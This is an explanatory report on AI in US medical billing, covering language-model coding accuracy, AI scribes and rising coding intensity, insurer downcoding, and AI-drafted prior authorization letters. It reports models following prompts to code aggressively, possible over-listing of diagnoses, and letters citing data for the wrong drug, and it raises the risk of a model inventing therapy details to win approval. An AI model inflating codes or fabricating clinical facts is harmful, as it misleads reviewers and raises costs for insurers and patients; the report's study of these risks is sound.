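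This test measured how well the model remembered codes. The model received "carpal tunnel syndrome, right upper limb" and had to produce G56.01. It did not have to read a note, decide whether the condition belonged on the claim or notice which hand the surgeon meant, so a model with perfect recall could still miscode a chart. A good human coder does all of that but looks up unfamiliar codes, and might therefore do badly on this test.

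The errors fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models are least reliable on facts that rarely appear in their training text. When Soroush and colleagues sampled 200 codes per system, weighted by how often the hospitals used them, GPT-4's exact matches rose to 75.5% for ICD-10-CM and 83.5% for CPT. Its mistakes usually began after the third character, so it often found the right family of conditions but got the details wrong. Soroush and colleagues also attribute errors to the way models split codes into tokens. These tokens don't match the code's structure, so the character for the side of the body may not be a separate token.

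The same research group later let models look up codes instead of relying on memory, which improved their diagnosis coding, according to Mount Sinai's *Adding a Lookup Step Makes AI Better at Assigning Medical Diagnosis Codes*. Newer models may also need less help. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025, on 33 orthopedic procedure notes, with three runs per note. None of them produced a nonexistent or badly formatted code, which is a large change from 2023, although the sample was small and covered only one specialty. The models still often chose real codes that were wrong for the procedure.

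### How studies score a list of codes

Most claims carry several codes, so researchers need a rule for scoring lists that are partly right. Suppose an expert codes a visit as G56.01 (carpal tunnel syndrome, right), E11.9 (type 2 diabetes) and I10 (high blood pressure). The model gives G56.00, E11.9, I10 and E78.5 (high cholesterol). The two lists contain five different codes and share two of them.

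| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Are the lists identical? | 0% |
| Jaccard similarity | 2 shared ÷ 5 different codes | 40% |
| Precision | 2 shared ÷ 4 from the model | 50% |
| Recall | 2 shared ÷ 3 from the expert | 67% |
| F1 | 2 × 2 shared ÷ (4 + 3) | 57% |

F1 combines precision, which falls when the model adds wrong codes, with recall, which falls when it leaves out correct ones. The same answer here scores from 0% to 67% depending on the measure, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which measure was used. All five measures count G56.00 as completely wrong, although it is much closer to the correct code than a code for a broken ankle would be.

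F1 can also stay nearly the same when precision and recall change in ways that matter. In *LearnActCoder*, Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent built on GPT-5 lessons drawn from its earlier mistakes. On 250 hospital stays, its precision for diagnosis codes rose from 36.1% to 40.3% and its recall fell from 48.0% to 44.8%, while F1 hardly changed. The agent added fewer codes that were missing from the billing record, but it also missed more of the codes that the record contained. That trade might suit a hospital that worries more about audits than about lost revenue.

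A July 2026 study of plastic surgery coding in *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open* reported very low scores because it used exact match, the strictest measure. According to HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026), two surgeons and two billing specialists agreed on the right CPT codes for each of 120 operative reports. An answer counted as correct only if it listed all of those codes and no others. The test ignored modifiers, so it did not check whether a claim gave the correct side of the body. The table shows the share of reports with a fully correct list, by the number of codes required.

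| Coder | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| Outside professional coders | 65.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| ProCode, a specialized tool | 100.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Part of the drop from left to right comes from requiring every code in a report to be correct. A coder with a 60% chance of getting each code right, independently of the others, would get all four codes right only 13% of the time. GPT-5 may therefore have gotten more than half of the individual codes right on complex reports, despite scoring 12.5%. The strict rule is still useful because an insurer may deny a claim over one missing or extra code.

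ProCode's 80% should be read with more caution. Six of the study's eight authors were affiliated with the tool's maker, which had trained it on about 55,000 operative reports, and the test reports came from the company's own data. The professional coders matched the panel on only 22.5% of complex reports, but they worked under unusual conditions, in a single pass and without being able to ask the surgeon questions. They may have made many mistakes or followed different conventions from the panel's. If conventions explain much of their low score, they could also explain some of ProCode's high score, because the tool may have learned its maker's conventions in training.

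Models score higher on more lenient measures, but still far too low for their codes to be billed without review. In *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached an F1 of 65.9% against two surgeons' codes, compared with 62.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 56.8% for GPT-5.2. F1 often fell below 40% on complicated operations. Gemini was the most consistent, assigning identical codes in all three runs for 72.7% of the notes, but Claude was more accurate, so consistency is weak evidence that the codes are right.

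Models sometimes score higher than people. *Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Procedure Extraction in Orthopedic Surgery* tested 14 models on 800 real operative notes, and the models scored up to 10 points higher than labels assigned by an administrator. However, they chose among 74 types of procedure, which is easier than choosing among thousands of CPT codes.

A model's score can change a great deal with the level of detail the task requires. Cook and colleagues trained Llama 3-70B, an open model, for medical coding, which raised its F1 on exact ICD-10-CM codes from 18% to 70%. The trained model scored 86% when it only had to find the broad category, and 63% when it also had to point to the supporting passage. They generated both the training and test charts with software, so the model may have partly learned patterns specific to that software, and real charts could be harder.

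A coding model's score also depends on the mix of patients. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* reports that CODEXA, a specialized coding model rather than a general-purpose one, had an F1 of 71% across a hospital network. Without the routine kidney dialysis visits, which are numerous and easy to code, its F1 was 57.86%.

### Choosing the visit level

Choosing the visit level takes the most judgment. For an ordinary office visit, the coder grades the problems the doctor addressed, the data the doctor reviewed or ordered, and the risk of the treatment. Each can be straightforward, low, moderate or high, and the visit gets the highest level that at least two of the three reach.

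Suppose an established patient has stable diabetes and stable high blood pressure, and her doctor switches one of her drugs for a cheaper one and orders no tests. Two stable chronic illnesses make the problems moderate, and managing a prescription drug makes the risk moderate. The visit is therefore moderate, or 99214, even though the doctor looked at almost no data. If the note only lists high blood pressure in her history and has no sentence showing that the doctor dealt with it, one stable chronic illness remains and the problems drop to low. Only the risk is then moderate, so the visit becomes a 99213, which has a lower price.

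*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes ProFees, a system that Oracle built for this task on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model grades the three elements with help from similar visits that an expert has already explained, then checks its grades against lists of common errors. The system repeats this three times and takes a majority vote on each element. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then applies the two-out-of-three rule and picks the code. This makes sense because the rule is mechanical and a program won't misapply it at random.

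On 99 test visits, ProFees was 33.73 percentage points more accurate than a simple prompt to the same model and 36.85 points more accurate than a commercial rule-based tool. (The paper's conclusion gives the lead over the commercial tool as 30.61 points, but its results table supports the larger figure.) ProFees was only 4.73 points more accurate than the best single prompt, which included the patient's other data and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Nassar and colleagues published these differences but not the underlying accuracy, so a buyer can't tell what share of visits ProFees would miscode.

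The disagreement among the human coders may be the more important result. Oracle's own expert coded the 117 visits used for development, which professional coders had already reviewed, and chose a different code on 65 of them (56%). The same expert's judgments then guided the prompts and served as the correct answers in the final test. ProFees may therefore be good at assigning visit levels in general, or it may just be good at agreeing with this expert. Its advantage held on the test visits where the expert and the professional coders agreed, which is some evidence that it is good in general.

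### Error or coding style

Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of disagreement in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, using 110 public notes of outpatient visits that two separate teams had coded for diagnoses. Agreement between the teams, measured by Jaccard similarity, was 73%. Clinical coders then judged whether the note could support each code from either team. They accepted 89.8% of one team's codes and 86.4% of the other's. Removing the rejected codes raised agreement only to 77%.

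In one case the two teams' lists shared no codes. The first team coded the patient's constipation as "other" and the second coded it as "unspecified." The first team also recorded that the patient was unvaccinated, and the second recorded that the patient had quadriplegia. An auditor found all four codes defensible, but a program that pays more for sicker patients could still pay far more for the second list.

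Shing and colleagues, who work at Amazon, attribute the remaining disagreement to coding style, meaning a consistent policy about what to code and how much documentation to require. This probably overstates the role of style, because the auditors judged only the codes that somebody had assigned. If one team omitted a code that the guidelines required and the other included it, the difference remained after the audit and counted as style.

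Their experiment gives better evidence that style exists. They described style with ten scales from 1 to 5, six for diagnoses and four for procedures. One scale covers which problems to code. For a man who comes in with worsening heart failure and also has diabetes, depression and acid reflux, a coder at 1 would record only the heart failure. A coder at 3 would add the diabetes and depression, because the doctor ordered a test for the diabetes and offered a referral for the depression. A coder at 5 would also add the reflux and any other problem in the record. Other scales cover how freely to infer diagnoses from drugs and test results, and whether to choose the lowest defensible visit level or the highest supportable one.

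For each of five collections of records, Shing and colleagues had a model estimate the usual style from a sample that people had already coded. They then put a description of that style in the prompt and had Claude Opus 4.8 code other records from the same collection. As controls, they used prompts that set every scale to 1 or every scale to 5. The table shows the F1 for diagnosis codes, in percent.

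| Records | No style given | Matching style | All at 1 | All at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarized outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 14.4 |
| The public notes, first team's codes | 47.7 | 69.6 | 50.7 | 27.5 |
| The public notes, second team's codes | 45.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| Inpatient discharge summaries | 48.8 | 46.1 | 10.7 | 38.4 |

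On outpatient records, a matching style description raised F1 by about 15 to 26 points without any retraining. Across all five collections, it also narrowed the gap between four prompting methods, which scored between 39% and 49% without it and between 52% and 56% with it. Much of the model's apparent lack of coding skill came from missing information about what the coders wanted.

Matching the style did not close the whole gap between the model and the human teams. Two lists with a Jaccard similarity of 73% have an F1 of 84%, but when 73% is an average over many notes, the average F1 can be anywhere from 73% to 84%. The human teams therefore agreed with each other at an F1 in that range, compared with 66% to 70% for the model with a matching style. Some of the remaining gap may be style that ten coarse scales fail to capture, as Shing and colleagues suggest, and some is probably error.

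The description did not help on inpatient records, where F1 fell slightly. Shing and colleagues suspect this is because they designed their scales for outpatient visits, which had about 2.3 codes each. The hospital stays averaged 14.5 codes and already scored near the top of several scales, which left little room to steer. Missing information could be another reason, since a description of style can't supply a diagnosis that is not in the text. The hospital's coders worked from the full record, but the model was given only the discharge summary. Ghaffari and colleagues met the same problem with hospital records, so they decline to call billing codes clinical truth. A model attributed 24.9% of their system's mismatches to gaps in the documentation, typically a billed code that the summary did not support. No professional coder checked that classification, so the figure is rough.

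A matching style had only a small benefit for procedure codes, perhaps because coders differ less in how they record procedures. It raised F1 by 5.4 points on the conversations and lowered it by 1.6 points on the notes from several hospitals.

### Calling a code an error

A code is not necessarily wrong because it differs from one coder's list. Assigning a code that the record cannot support is an error whoever does it, and so is omitting one that the guidelines require. When two codes are both defensible, the accuracy score depends on whose list is the answer key. The audit by Shing and colleagues found that the human lists also contained some indefensible codes, so a model could lose points for a correct answer.

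Some disagreements are mistakes rather than differences in style. In the carpal tunnel example, G56.00 is a mistake because the note includes the word "right" and the coder should use it under the guidelines. Shing and colleagues also warn that some preferences come close to breaking the rules, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor called only probable. They measure such preferences on their scales but don't endorse them.

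Setting every scale to 5 amounts to an instruction to code aggressively, and the model followed it. F1 for diagnosis codes fell by about 10 to 21 points on all five collections, and F1 for procedure codes on the conversations fell from 60.2% to 5.6%. These figures measure agreement with human coders, so they don't show how much a bill would rise. But the instruction was to code every documented problem, all mentioned comorbidities and the highest visit level the note can support, all of which push coding intensity upward.

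Claude Opus 4.8 may list more diagnoses than human coders do even when it isn't instructed to, since telling it to code as little as possible raised its agreement with the coders on three of the four outpatient sets. Other models may behave differently, and none of the tests described here covers the models released in autumn 2026.

A hospital or vendor could write a much milder instruction than all 5s, such as a request to capture every supported diagnosis, and might mean only to avoid omissions. An auditor could not detect the resulting drift from single claims. The auditor would need the prompt, or the same notes coded with and without it, to find out why the codes had shifted.

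## When AI-written notes raise the bill

A coder can bill only for what the note contains. If an AI scribe writes fuller notes than the doctor used to, bills can rise even if the coders work the same way as before. Axios reported that insurers and healthcare providers in a Peterson Health Technology Institute working group agreed that coding intensity had risen, although good data for 2025 were still missing in April 2026. They disagree about whether the care justifies the higher bills.

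### From the conversation to the payment

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about an arthritic knee. The doctor suggests exercises, checks her blood pressure and renews her blood pressure tablets. If the doctor writes the note from memory that evening and mentions only the knee, the note supports a 99213. An AI scribe working from the recording also includes the blood pressure check and the prescription, which makes the visit a 99214 under the two-out-of-three rule. The higher code reflects work the doctor did but left out of the note written from memory.

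If the doctor only asked whether she was still taking her blood pressure tablets, and she said yes, the scribe might write "hypertension, stable, continue current medication," which could support the same code. Someone who reads only the note may be unable to tell the two visits apart.

Insurers usually pay a single price for a hospital stay, based on its diagnosis-related group (DRG). A secondary diagnosis (a condition other than the main reason for the stay) can move the patient into a more expensive group. AI scribes add detail to the notes, and separate coding software can search notes and laboratory results for more diagnoses to bill.

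In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, private insurers provide Medicare coverage, and the government pays them more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*). Doctors gain only if their contracts give them a share of the extra money.

Hannah Neprash and Paige Nong discussed how AI scribes affect billing in a January 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash says that scribes might save money by reducing burnout and staff turnover, but that their billing tools may raise spending overall. A scribe could also turn a preventive visit into a visit about a medical problem, and the patient might find out only from an unexpectedly high bill. The NIHCM Foundation funded the analysis.

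### What one level adds up to

The extra payment per visit is small. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the difference between codes. If a scribe moved 5% of visits up one level in a group of 200 doctors with 3,000 visits each per year, each doctor would bill about three more visits a week at the higher price, which is hard to notice. Across the group, that would add $300,000 to $1.2 million a year from 30,000 visits.

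Neprash puts the price of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month, or $720,000 to $1.2 million a year for this group. At $40 a visit, the higher codes would pay for the whole subscription. The group would then have little financial reason to check whether the codes are right.

### Studies of office visits

Trilliant Health, a health data company, studied claims from six large health systems that had announced they used AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. The share for new patients rose by 12 to 20 points, reaching 80% at one system.

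This is weak evidence about scribes, because the study had no comparison group and covered several years before most of the recent growth in their use. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in 2021 to give less weight to the patient's history and physical exam. Trilliant Health's earlier analysis, which did not select for offices that used scribes, found that 99214's share of physician office visits rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

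Trilliant Health thinks the increase probably reflects better documentation. It considers fraud unlikely because fraud would require vendors or unrelated health systems to conspire. But one default setting in a popular product could raise the billing codes of thousands of doctors without any conspiracy. Trilliant advises providers, insurers and drugmakers, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), so it has customers on both sides of the dispute.

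A study at UCSF Health in San Francisco has a better design. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians who adopted one of two commercial scribes with 867 who did not, using 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. It measured how much more billing changed for adopters than for non-adopters, which removes the effect of anything that changed billing equally for both groups.

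The study measured billed work in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to price services. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (5.8%) and had 0.80 more visits (2.8%), according to UCSF. Roughly half the gain therefore came from extra visits and half from billing more per visit. The increase per visit was 0.04 RVUs, or about $1.30 at the Medicare rate the study used. Billing one visit in 30 at the next level up, for about $40 more, would have the same effect.

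The total gain was $3,044 per physician per year, less than a scribe costs at the prices Neprash gives. Insurers did not deny more of the adopters' claims, but this is weak evidence that the claims were accurate, because insurers generally pay without reading the note. Holmgren and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing for more than the care justifies).

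The physicians also chose whether to use a scribe. The study counted them as adopters once they had access, even for visits when they didn't use it, so a scribe's effect on the notes it writes could be larger than the study's estimate. The researchers work for the institution whose revenue they studied, and a private gift partly funded the work.

Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the UCSF amount.

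*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports the largest rise in billed work, about 20%, among 1,868 physicians at a network that introduced the Abridge scribe in stages. However, the paper also gives the increase as 35 work units on a monthly average of 226.8, which is about 15%.

Their explanation of the increase also seems incomplete. Physicians had five or six more visits a month and billed about three more at the two highest levels. If all six extra visits were 99215s, worth 2.80 units each, and three other visits moved from 99213 (1.30 units) to 99215, that would add about 21 units. The remaining 14 would have to come from something else, such as procedures.

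Aslim and colleagues conclude that the higher levels reflect care the physicians really delivered, because the scribe records visits more completely. That may be true, but they did not report auditing the charts to check. They used data from Abridge's platform and thank the company for administrative support.

### Studies of hospital bills

The main evidence on hospital stays comes from Blue Health Intelligence, which analyzes data for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. These insurers pay less when hospitals code less intensively. The Blue Health Intelligence report, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth in complex cases, the share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%. In the other hospitals, it rose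 from 51.2% to 55.4%.

Wennberg and colleagues grouped the hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by AI use, so the groups were bound to differ in growth. Digital Health Insights points out that the research does not identify which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The fast-growing group also started lower, so part of its increase may have been catching up, although it ended higher than the rest.

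They then looked at acute posthemorrhagic anemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, in women who had given birth. This table compares hospitals where the diagnosis grew by at least 30% with the others, as a share of maternity admissions:

| Hospitals | Anemia, 2022 | Anemia, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in the diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
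| Little or no growth | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The best-known cost estimates are less well documented. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* states that about $663 million of inpatient spending "may be tied" to AI coding tools, and that at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be linked to more aggressive coding. It does not explain how the researchers calculated either figure, and neither appears in the report by Wennberg and colleagues. That report attributes about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member to coding intensity, whether or not AI was involved. It also estimates $22 million in extra maternity spending over the whole study period, which the association describes as one year's cost.

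In September 2026 the association published a new estimate of $942 million in extra costs from 2023 to 2025. About 70% came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026). This period overlaps with those of the earlier estimates, so the figures should not be added together. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, said the increase may include "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely (Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

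### Missing diagnoses or inflated ones

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues for a reasonable alternative explanation, that patients are sicker because the population is aging, chronic disease is more common and simpler cases have moved out of hospitals. It also cites changes in the coding rules and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. The association accuses insurers of inconsistency because they describe their own members as sicker when that raises payments to insurers. That complaint is fair, but it isn't evidence that the hospitals' codes are right. An aging population also doesn't explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

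A change in who reviews the charts might explain the jump. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not every hospital's documentation team reviews maternity cases, and that teams that do often record this anemia. A hospital that started reviewing maternity cases could see a sudden increase in recorded anemia without using AI.

Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, also objects to using transfusions as the test. Doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or monitoring, so a woman can have the condition without needing blood. The insurers' own data support this, because even hospitals with stable coding recorded the anemia about seven times as often as a transfusion. Flat transfusion rates suggest that the added cases were mostly mild, not false. Researchers could learn more by checking whether iron treatment and repeat blood tests became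 more common along with the diagnosis.

The strongest evidence of overstatement is a chart audit by one Blue Cross insurer. It examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions between 2022 and 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria.

If the audited charts were typical, fewer than 4.7 of every 100 maternity admissions had a supported diagnosis of this anemia, and about 19 or more had an unsupported one. The supported share could still be higher than the 2.9% the hospitals coded before, so both explanations may be partly true even here. Most of the increase, though, looks like overstatement. The insurer picked an extreme case and used its own obstetrician, and the report gives neither the number of charts nor the exact criteria. The audit didn't establish whether AI had suggested the codes.

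Accurate coding can raise spending too. In the first version of the knee visit, the doctor does the same work as before, but the insurer now pays for a 99214, the correct code, instead of a 99213. An audit can't settle whether the old price was fair. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement*, Allison Oakes of Trilliant Health asks whether the coding rules need rethinking.

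For office visits, the most direct check would be to compare signed notes with recordings. Dai and colleagues recommend random comparisons to detect "chart-stuffing," and Trilliant Health argues that insurers could use scribe records to verify claims they suspect. But the recordings may be deleted before an insurer questions a claim. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied kept audio and transcripts for only 30 days.

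To test how much a tool's instructions matter, researchers could give a model the same notes twice, asking once for the correct codes and once for codes that raise revenue. Auditors who did not know which request produced which codes would then judge whether the notes supported them. The aggressive-coding test by Shing and colleagues was similar but lacked this last step.

### Automatic downcoding

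Some insurers have started to lower codes automatically. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began reducing many claims at the two highest visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews. Dai and colleagues do not say whether the insurers' software uses a language model or simpler rules.

Insurers have a practical reason to automate the review of notes, because paying someone to read a note costs too much if the most the insurer can recover is $40. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) describes a PwC survey of actuaries at 27 health plans. Nearly 70% of them ranked AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers. These actuaries work for the companies that pay the bills, and PwC attributes more of the cost increase to labor,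 supplies and greater use of care than to these tools.

Automatic cuts can also take money from doctors who coded correctly. The American Hospital Association says insurers often lower codes without reviewing the medical record. Suppose an insurer cuts 1,000 claims from 99214 to 99213, saving $40 on each, and 800 of them were accurate. The insurer avoids overpaying $8,000 but withholds $32,000 that the doctors had earned. The doctors can appeal, but an appeal that takes more than $40 of staff time loses money even when it succeeds. The association says insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal. The reversals show that some cuts were wrong, but offices probably appeal their strongest claims, so the success rate would overstate the share of all cuts that were wrong.

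Small practices may suffer most. Dai and colleagues expect large health systems to adopt AI scribes first and to have the staff to adjust them. They also expect insurers to respond by lowering payment rates for everyone. A practice that buys a scribe late, or never, could miss the early gains and still face the lower rates. Downcoding also gives doctors who already code accurately a reason to buy a scribe, because a longer note is easier to defend. Dai and colleagues suggest that regulators make insurers' downcoding criteria transparent and open to appeal.

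## Requesting and deciding prior authorization

Insurers usually pay bills without reading the note, but with prior authorization they read a request before they agree to pay. Software may now write that request and do much of the reading. Tests suggest that language models write these requests well, apart from some details that insurers need. Little is known about how accurately models decide requests.

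### One request from start to finish

The insurer of the patient with back pain requires six weeks of physical therapy before it will approve the MRI scan. To request the scan, someone in the doctor's office gathers the evidence from her chart, enters the diagnosis and procedure codes in the insurer's portal and often attaches a letter. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools that can do most of this, including finding the facts, explaining the medical need and checking that the request is complete.

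The insurer's software compares the request with the coverage rules and may approve it immediately. Otherwise the request goes to a reviewer, who can approve it, ask for more records or propose a denial. The law requires many health plans to have a medical professional review every denial. A language model could read the attached notes, judge whether the patient meets the coverage rules, summarize the file for the reviewer or draft the decision letter. In a 2024 survey cited by Mello and colleagues, 37% of large insurers used some kind of AI for prior authorization, but fewer than a quarter told doctors when they had used it.

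After a denial, the doctor can send more information or appeal. AI tools can draft the appeal and predict which denials an insurer is likely to reverse. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

### Tests of AI-written letters

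In March 2026, Awan and Raza published the broadest test of these letters, *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*. They invented 45 patients, nine in each of five specialties, and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a letter for every patient. The prompt gave the diagnosis with its ICD-10 code, the treatment and dose, and everything the patient had already tried. It left out the insurer's criteria, so the models had to infer what the insurer might object to.

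Awan and Raza scored each letter from 0 to 2 on six points:

- accuracy of the codes, drugs and doses
- an argument for medical need that fits this patient
- a full account of earlier treatments
- anticipation of the insurer's likely objection
- required parts, such as the date and signature block
- professional tone and consistency

Claude averaged 11.98 out of 12 points, Gemini 11.82 and GPT-4o 11.69. The models differed most in anticipating objections. In 16 cases the insurer required step therapy, meaning the patient must first try certain other treatments, usually cheaper ones. Claude fully addressed that requirement in 15 of these cases, Gemini in 14 and GPT-4o in 8. The averages may be slightly too high, because a program did the first scoring and people then checked only for points it had wrongly withheld.

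The letters did much worse on administrative details outside the six-part score. This table shows how many of each model's 45 letters included them:

| Detail | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code for the treatment | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Length of the approval requested | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Place of treatment | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Follow-up plan | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Many insurers' systems need the billing code to route a request. The study recorded only whether a letter included one, not whether it was correct. The prompt apparently supplied only diagnosis codes, so the models probably recalled the billing codes from training, which is unreliable. Awan and Raza recommend that ordinary software copy such details from the office's records, which seems sensible because the office already has most of them.

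Awan and Raza report no confirmed fabrications in the 135 letters, but they describe checking only five in detail against the patient's facts. Finding no errors in five randomly chosen letters would still be consistent with errors in up to about 45% of all letters, at 95% confidence. The prompt also supplied every clinical fact the models needed, which made fabrication less likely.

In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write letters for 29 invented nephrology cases on September 4, 2025. The model had to choose the most specific ICD-10 codes and cite at least one source with a web link. Two reviewers checked every letter, and a third settled their disagreements.

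The diagnosis codes were correct in 23 letters (79.3%). Most of the errors concerned the stage of chronic kidney disease. For example, the model used the stage 3b code for patients whose test results put them in the milder stage 3a. Another letter listed contradictory codes, one for a disease with kidney involvement and one for the same disease without it.

The citation errors would be hard for a busy doctor to notice. A letter for nedosiran relied on data for a different drug, lumasiran. A letter for Velphoro, which lowers phosphate, cited a real trial of an anemia drug. A third letter cited a real guideline with a broken link. Aiumtrakul and colleagues count 27 letters with valid references, but that total seems to include the Velphoro letter, so 26 may be more accurate.

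They rated the clinical reasoning as strong in 26 of the 29 letters. One of the other three, for eculizumab, did not mention vaccination against meningococcal disease, an essential precaution with that drug. About ten letters had faults of some kind that needed correction. Neither study tested a model released in 2026, so these results may not hold for current models.

### Why a persuasive letter can fail or mislead

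A letter can make a good medical case without saying that the patient meets the insurer's requirements. In one of Awan and Raza's scenarios, a patient with arthritic knees needed injections that Medicare Advantage plans cover only after steroid injections and physical therapy have failed. All three models mentioned the earlier treatments, but none pointed out that the patient therefore met this requirement. A hurried reviewer, or a program that searches for a particular statement, might not make that connection.

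An error can also make a letter more persuasive. For example, a model that has learned what insurers require might write that the back pain patient had six weeks of therapy instead of two. Neither study tested this risk, because both used tidy summaries instead of real charts. Awan and Raza warn that errors are probably more likely when records are incomplete and the model has to fill the gaps.

Claude used urgent language in 32 of its 45 letters and GPT-4o in only 9. Both wrote about the same patients, so the difference can't reflect medical need. A reviewer who prioritizes urgent-sounding requests would therefore be favoring some requests partly because of which model wrote them.

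Awan and Raza estimate that AI drafts could save the average practice 7 to 14 hours a week, assuming a doctor spends 5 to 10 minutes reviewing each draft instead of 20 to 30 minutes writing a letter. Checking the therapy dates against the chart could use up much of the time saved. Neither study measured whether insurers approved more requests, so letters that score high may not win more approvals.

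### Insurers' earlier algorithms

Insurers were automating these decisions before they had modern language models. UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to predict how long patients would need nursing or rehabilitation care after a hospital stay. In 2023 families sued, alleging that the company cut off care based on these predictions. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

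Cigna's PxDx system compared diagnosis codes with the procedures Cigna would pay for and sent mismatches to the company's doctors in batches. It handled claims for care that patients had already received, not requests for prior authorization. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case.

In 2025, federal judges allowed parts of the lawsuits against both companies to continue. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* gives April 29, 2026 as UnitedHealth's deadline to produce tens of thousands of documents about nH Predict. The documents could help show how much weight UnitedHealth's staff gave to nH Predict's estimates. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, report that AI-assisted denials have led to congressional investigations and caused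 key healthcare providers to leave some insurers' networks.

### Language models as reviewers

Mello and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance. The published research on language models mostly concerns tools that assist a reviewer. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system that finds the relevant policy passages, turns them into explicit facts and rules, and gives a rationale that a human reviewer can check. The system improved F1 by 4.5% and cut the cost of running the model by 44%. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many real requests the system would decide wrongly.

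*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) suggests that using language models to predict whether an appeal will succeed could help patients who have no expert support, but warns that a wrong prediction could dissuade a patient from filing an appeal that would have succeeded.

Mello and colleagues worry that tools trained on an insurer's past decisions will learn its past mistakes. A similar problem could arise without training if software retrieves old cases and gives them to the model as examples. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) measures this by giving models the same earlier cases with all of them marked "approve," all marked "deny," or none marked. If the approval rate changes with the labels, the model is following past outcomes as well as the facts. An insurer could run this test on its own tool before using it.

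### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The largest public experiment with AI in prior authorization is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started it in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services in traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. These include epidural steroid injections for back pain, some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. In 2023, care that required prior authorization made up less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

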